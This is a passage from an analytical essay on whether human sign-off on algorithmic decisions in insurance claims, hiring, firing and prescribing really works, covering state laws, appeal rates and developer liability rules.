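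At that speed, all 300,000 reviews took about 100 hours. Even at two minutes per claim, they would have taken 10,000. Cigna replied that the software was simple sorting technology and that the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't cause anyone to go without care. That is a fair distinction, but patients could still be left with the bill. The software was also not a language model. The case is good evidence of how little review can lie behind a legally required signature, but not of how long insurers' doctors usually take.

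Two state laws now try to require a real review.

| | California, SB 1120 | Arizona, HB 2175 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2025 | July 2026 |
| Who must decide | A physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | The insurer's medical director |
| What that person must do | Consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances | Review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment |
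| Limit on automation | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | The medical director may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source |
| Rules for the software | It must use the patient's own clinical information, must not discriminate and must be open to inspection | No separate rules |

Arizona's law is simpler and covers shortcuts that don't involve AI, such as signing whatever a nurse recommends. California's lets regulators inspect the software and look for patterns that no individual reviewer would see. Cigna couldn't avoid either law by arguing that its system isn't AI, since California's covers any algorithm or software tool.

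Both laws require a person only for refusals, so an insurer can approve claims automatically. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal may deprive a patient of treatment. If an insurer refuses 1,500 of 10,000 claims, its reviewers don't have to check the other 8,500. For prescriptions, wrongly approving a request is usually the more dangerous error, so the same principle would require a physician to approve renewals but let the software refuse or escalate requests by itself, provided patients didn't run out of tablets while they waited.

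Neither law sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to measure the errors their reviewers catch. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't have considered the patient's history, so reviews that short would clearly break both laws. It is harder to say whether 40 seconds is enough. Regulators could require insurers to report review times and to have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' health costs directly, which leaves out a large share of Americans with health insurance through their jobs.

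### Hiring and firing

In recruitment, human review may cover only the applicants the software ranks highly. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system that extracts information from CVs, scores each applicant and gives a ranked shortlist to recruiters, who make the final decision. But if 500 people apply and the shortlist has 20 names, the recruiters may never look at the other 480. The decision on those applicants would then be fully automated, and under the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment their scores would probably count as decisions. An employer could check a random sample of rejected applications for good candidates.

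Punzi and colleagues also found that a company that builds a recruitment tool on another developer's language model is responsible for complying with the AI Act but may not get the technical information it needs from that developer. The employer's reviewers then know even less about where the system tends to fail.

California's September 2026 ban on decisions made by AI alone applies to firing rather than hiring. Review is more likely to work here, since an employer fires far fewer people than it rejects as applicants, and a manager usually knows the worker. If software recommends firing a driver for ten late deliveries, her manager may know that a flood closed the road that week. However, "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely" in the GDPR, because a manager who signs every recommendation is involved in the decision without adding anything to it.

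### How a reviewer can make a bad system acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. For example, an agency might want to decide benefit claims with software that critics consider too unreliable. If the agency promises that an official will check every decision, the critics' objection becomes much weaker, and the software goes into use even though the official won't catch most of its errors.

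In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that a growing number of studies find people more comfortable with AI in high-risk settings when a human is involved. These people may assume that the human can explain the decision, change it or answer for it. If a doctor reviewing an AI's decision can't do any of those things, patients will trust the system more without being any safer.

The reviewers may also lack power. EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to grade students in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied. The government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days, after a public outcry.

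Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. The demand for evidence is the strongest part of his proposal, and it would apply equally well to companies. His general pessimism about reviewers is less convincing now, because the measured rates at which they catch errors in medicine are poor but well above zero. His argument that weak review legitimises the use of algorithms matters most where the public accepted a system because it was promised human review, and much less where people would accept the system anyway.

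### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots who had mostly been supervising automation had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes, and public accounts focused more on those mistakes than on a design that had left the pilots little practice for such an emergency. Case studies like this show that blame can be misplaced, but they can't establish how often that happens.

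Toro-Tobon and colleagues made a similar argument about medicine in *The BMJ* in May 2026, contending that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. US and EU regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before acting on them. This makes clinicians ultimately responsible for systems they did not build and often can't inspect, while also caring for patients. A clinician who overrides a correct warning may be liable for a delayed diagnosis.

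The problem is probably worst for the least regulated tools. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that AI in radiology is regulated as a medical device, but the general-purpose language models used in primary care often aren't regulated. When no regulator checks the product, the doctor may be the only safeguard.

Doctors should still be liable in some cases. Suppose the physician approves the lisinopril renewal even though the patient's positive pregnancy test is on the screen. She could easily have prevented the injury, so it is reasonable to hold her responsible. If the software had no question about pregnancy and the service gave her 30 seconds per case, the developer and the service had much more control. They could have added one question that covered every patient, while she would have had to notice it was missing hundreds of times a day. Responsibility should depend on who could realistically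 have prevented the error, and a physician's signature is weak evidence that she could have.

### Whether appeals can replace prior review

Human involvement has benefits beyond catching errors. A named person can listen to an appeal, consider facts that aren't in the file and be held to account. Most of these benefits don't depend on a person reviewing every case in advance.

An appeals process requires human review only after someone objects, which is a weakness because few people do. KFF, a US health policy organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of refusals by private Medicare plans, although 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. For every 1,000 refusals, that is 117 appeals and about 96 successes.

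People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 82% of the other 883 refusals were also wrong. But if even a quarter were wrong, about 220 errors would remain, more than twice as many as the appeals corrected. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal its software-assisted refusals, according to ProPublica. An insurer could correct more of these errors by sending a random sample of refusals to an independent reviewer, whether or not the patient appealed, and reopening similar cases when the reviewer finds an error.

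Appeals work best for errors that people notice and have a reason to contest, such as a wrongful refusal of treatment. A patient whose lisinopril is wrongly renewed gets what she asked for, so she won't appeal until something goes wrong. Rejected job applicants know the result but often not the reason. The AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, which would help them decide whether to object.

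A bank can correct a wrongly refused loan a week later with limited damage, but a week without urgent treatment may cause irreversible harm. In urgent cases, an appeal is an adequate substitute for human review beforehand only if treatment continues until someone has heard the appeal.

### Facts outside the file

A human decision-maker can learn that a benefit claimant missed her appointment because she was in hospital, and can make an exception that no rule provides for. This is a good reason to give claimants access to a person, but it does little to justify prior review by someone who sees only the model's file.

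A service could instead ask everyone whether the file leaves out anything important, and let anyone who answers yes speak to a person before the decision takes effect. Far fewer cases would then need a person's time. However, people would have to know which facts matter and be able to explain them. Someone who is confused, frightened or not fluent in the language may not ask for help, so staff would need to contact some people without waiting for a request.

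### Audits, insurance and developer liability

Someone can be accountable for a system without approving each of its decisions. An organisation could name a medical director who chooses the model, sets the escalation rules, reads the audits and has the power to stop the service. She would have more control over the error rate than a physician working through a queue, so it would be fairer to hold her responsible for it. The audits would also show her and any regulator whether the system treats some groups worse than others.

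Developer liability puts the cost of errors on the company best placed to fix them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to hold developers liable. Bauer explains that it requires companies to disclose evidence. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though the company can challenge this presumption. The directive covers injuries and damage to property or data, so it could help a patient harmed by a prescription but not an applicant whose only harm was missing out on a job. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

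Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent errors if victims often can't prove them. Bauer's model shows how large a promised payment would have to be to make up for this. If a loss is *v* and the chance of proving the failure is *θ*, the payment *L* has to satisfy:

*L* ≥ *v*/*θ*

The chance of proof falls if the system that checks the work shares a model with the one that produced it, because both may make the same error:

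*θ* = *θ*₀(1 − *ξκ*)

Here *θ*₀ is the chance of proof with an independent check, *ξ* is how far the two systems rely on the same model, and *κ* is the share of errors they have in common. If *θ*₀ is 80% and *ξκ* is 25%, *θ* is 60%. A loss of $90,000 would then require a payment of $150,000. If a court awarded only the actual loss, victims would receive $54,000 on average, and the developer would bear only 60% of the harm.

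A company could promise the larger amount in its contracts, but courts in some countries won't enforce payments far above the actual loss, and the company might not have the money. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, chose the model's inputs to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from market data, so the formula is more useful than any particular result.

Liability insurance can ensure that victims get paid, and an insurer may demand audits or charge more for a system with a poor record. But Bauer reports that in January 2026 some insurers began excluding claims involving generative AI. A regulator that wants to rely on insurance would have to require it as a condition of operating and check that the policy pays for errors the model makes without a human reviewer.

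Appeals, audits and compensation work after the decision. They can correct a refused claim, improve the system for later patients or pay for someone's care, but they can't reverse an injury to a fetus. Of the functions here, only preventing irreversible harm in the individual case therefore needs a check before the decision. A fixed rule about lisinopril and pregnancy can provide that check without a person reading every file, and it isn't affected by fatigue.
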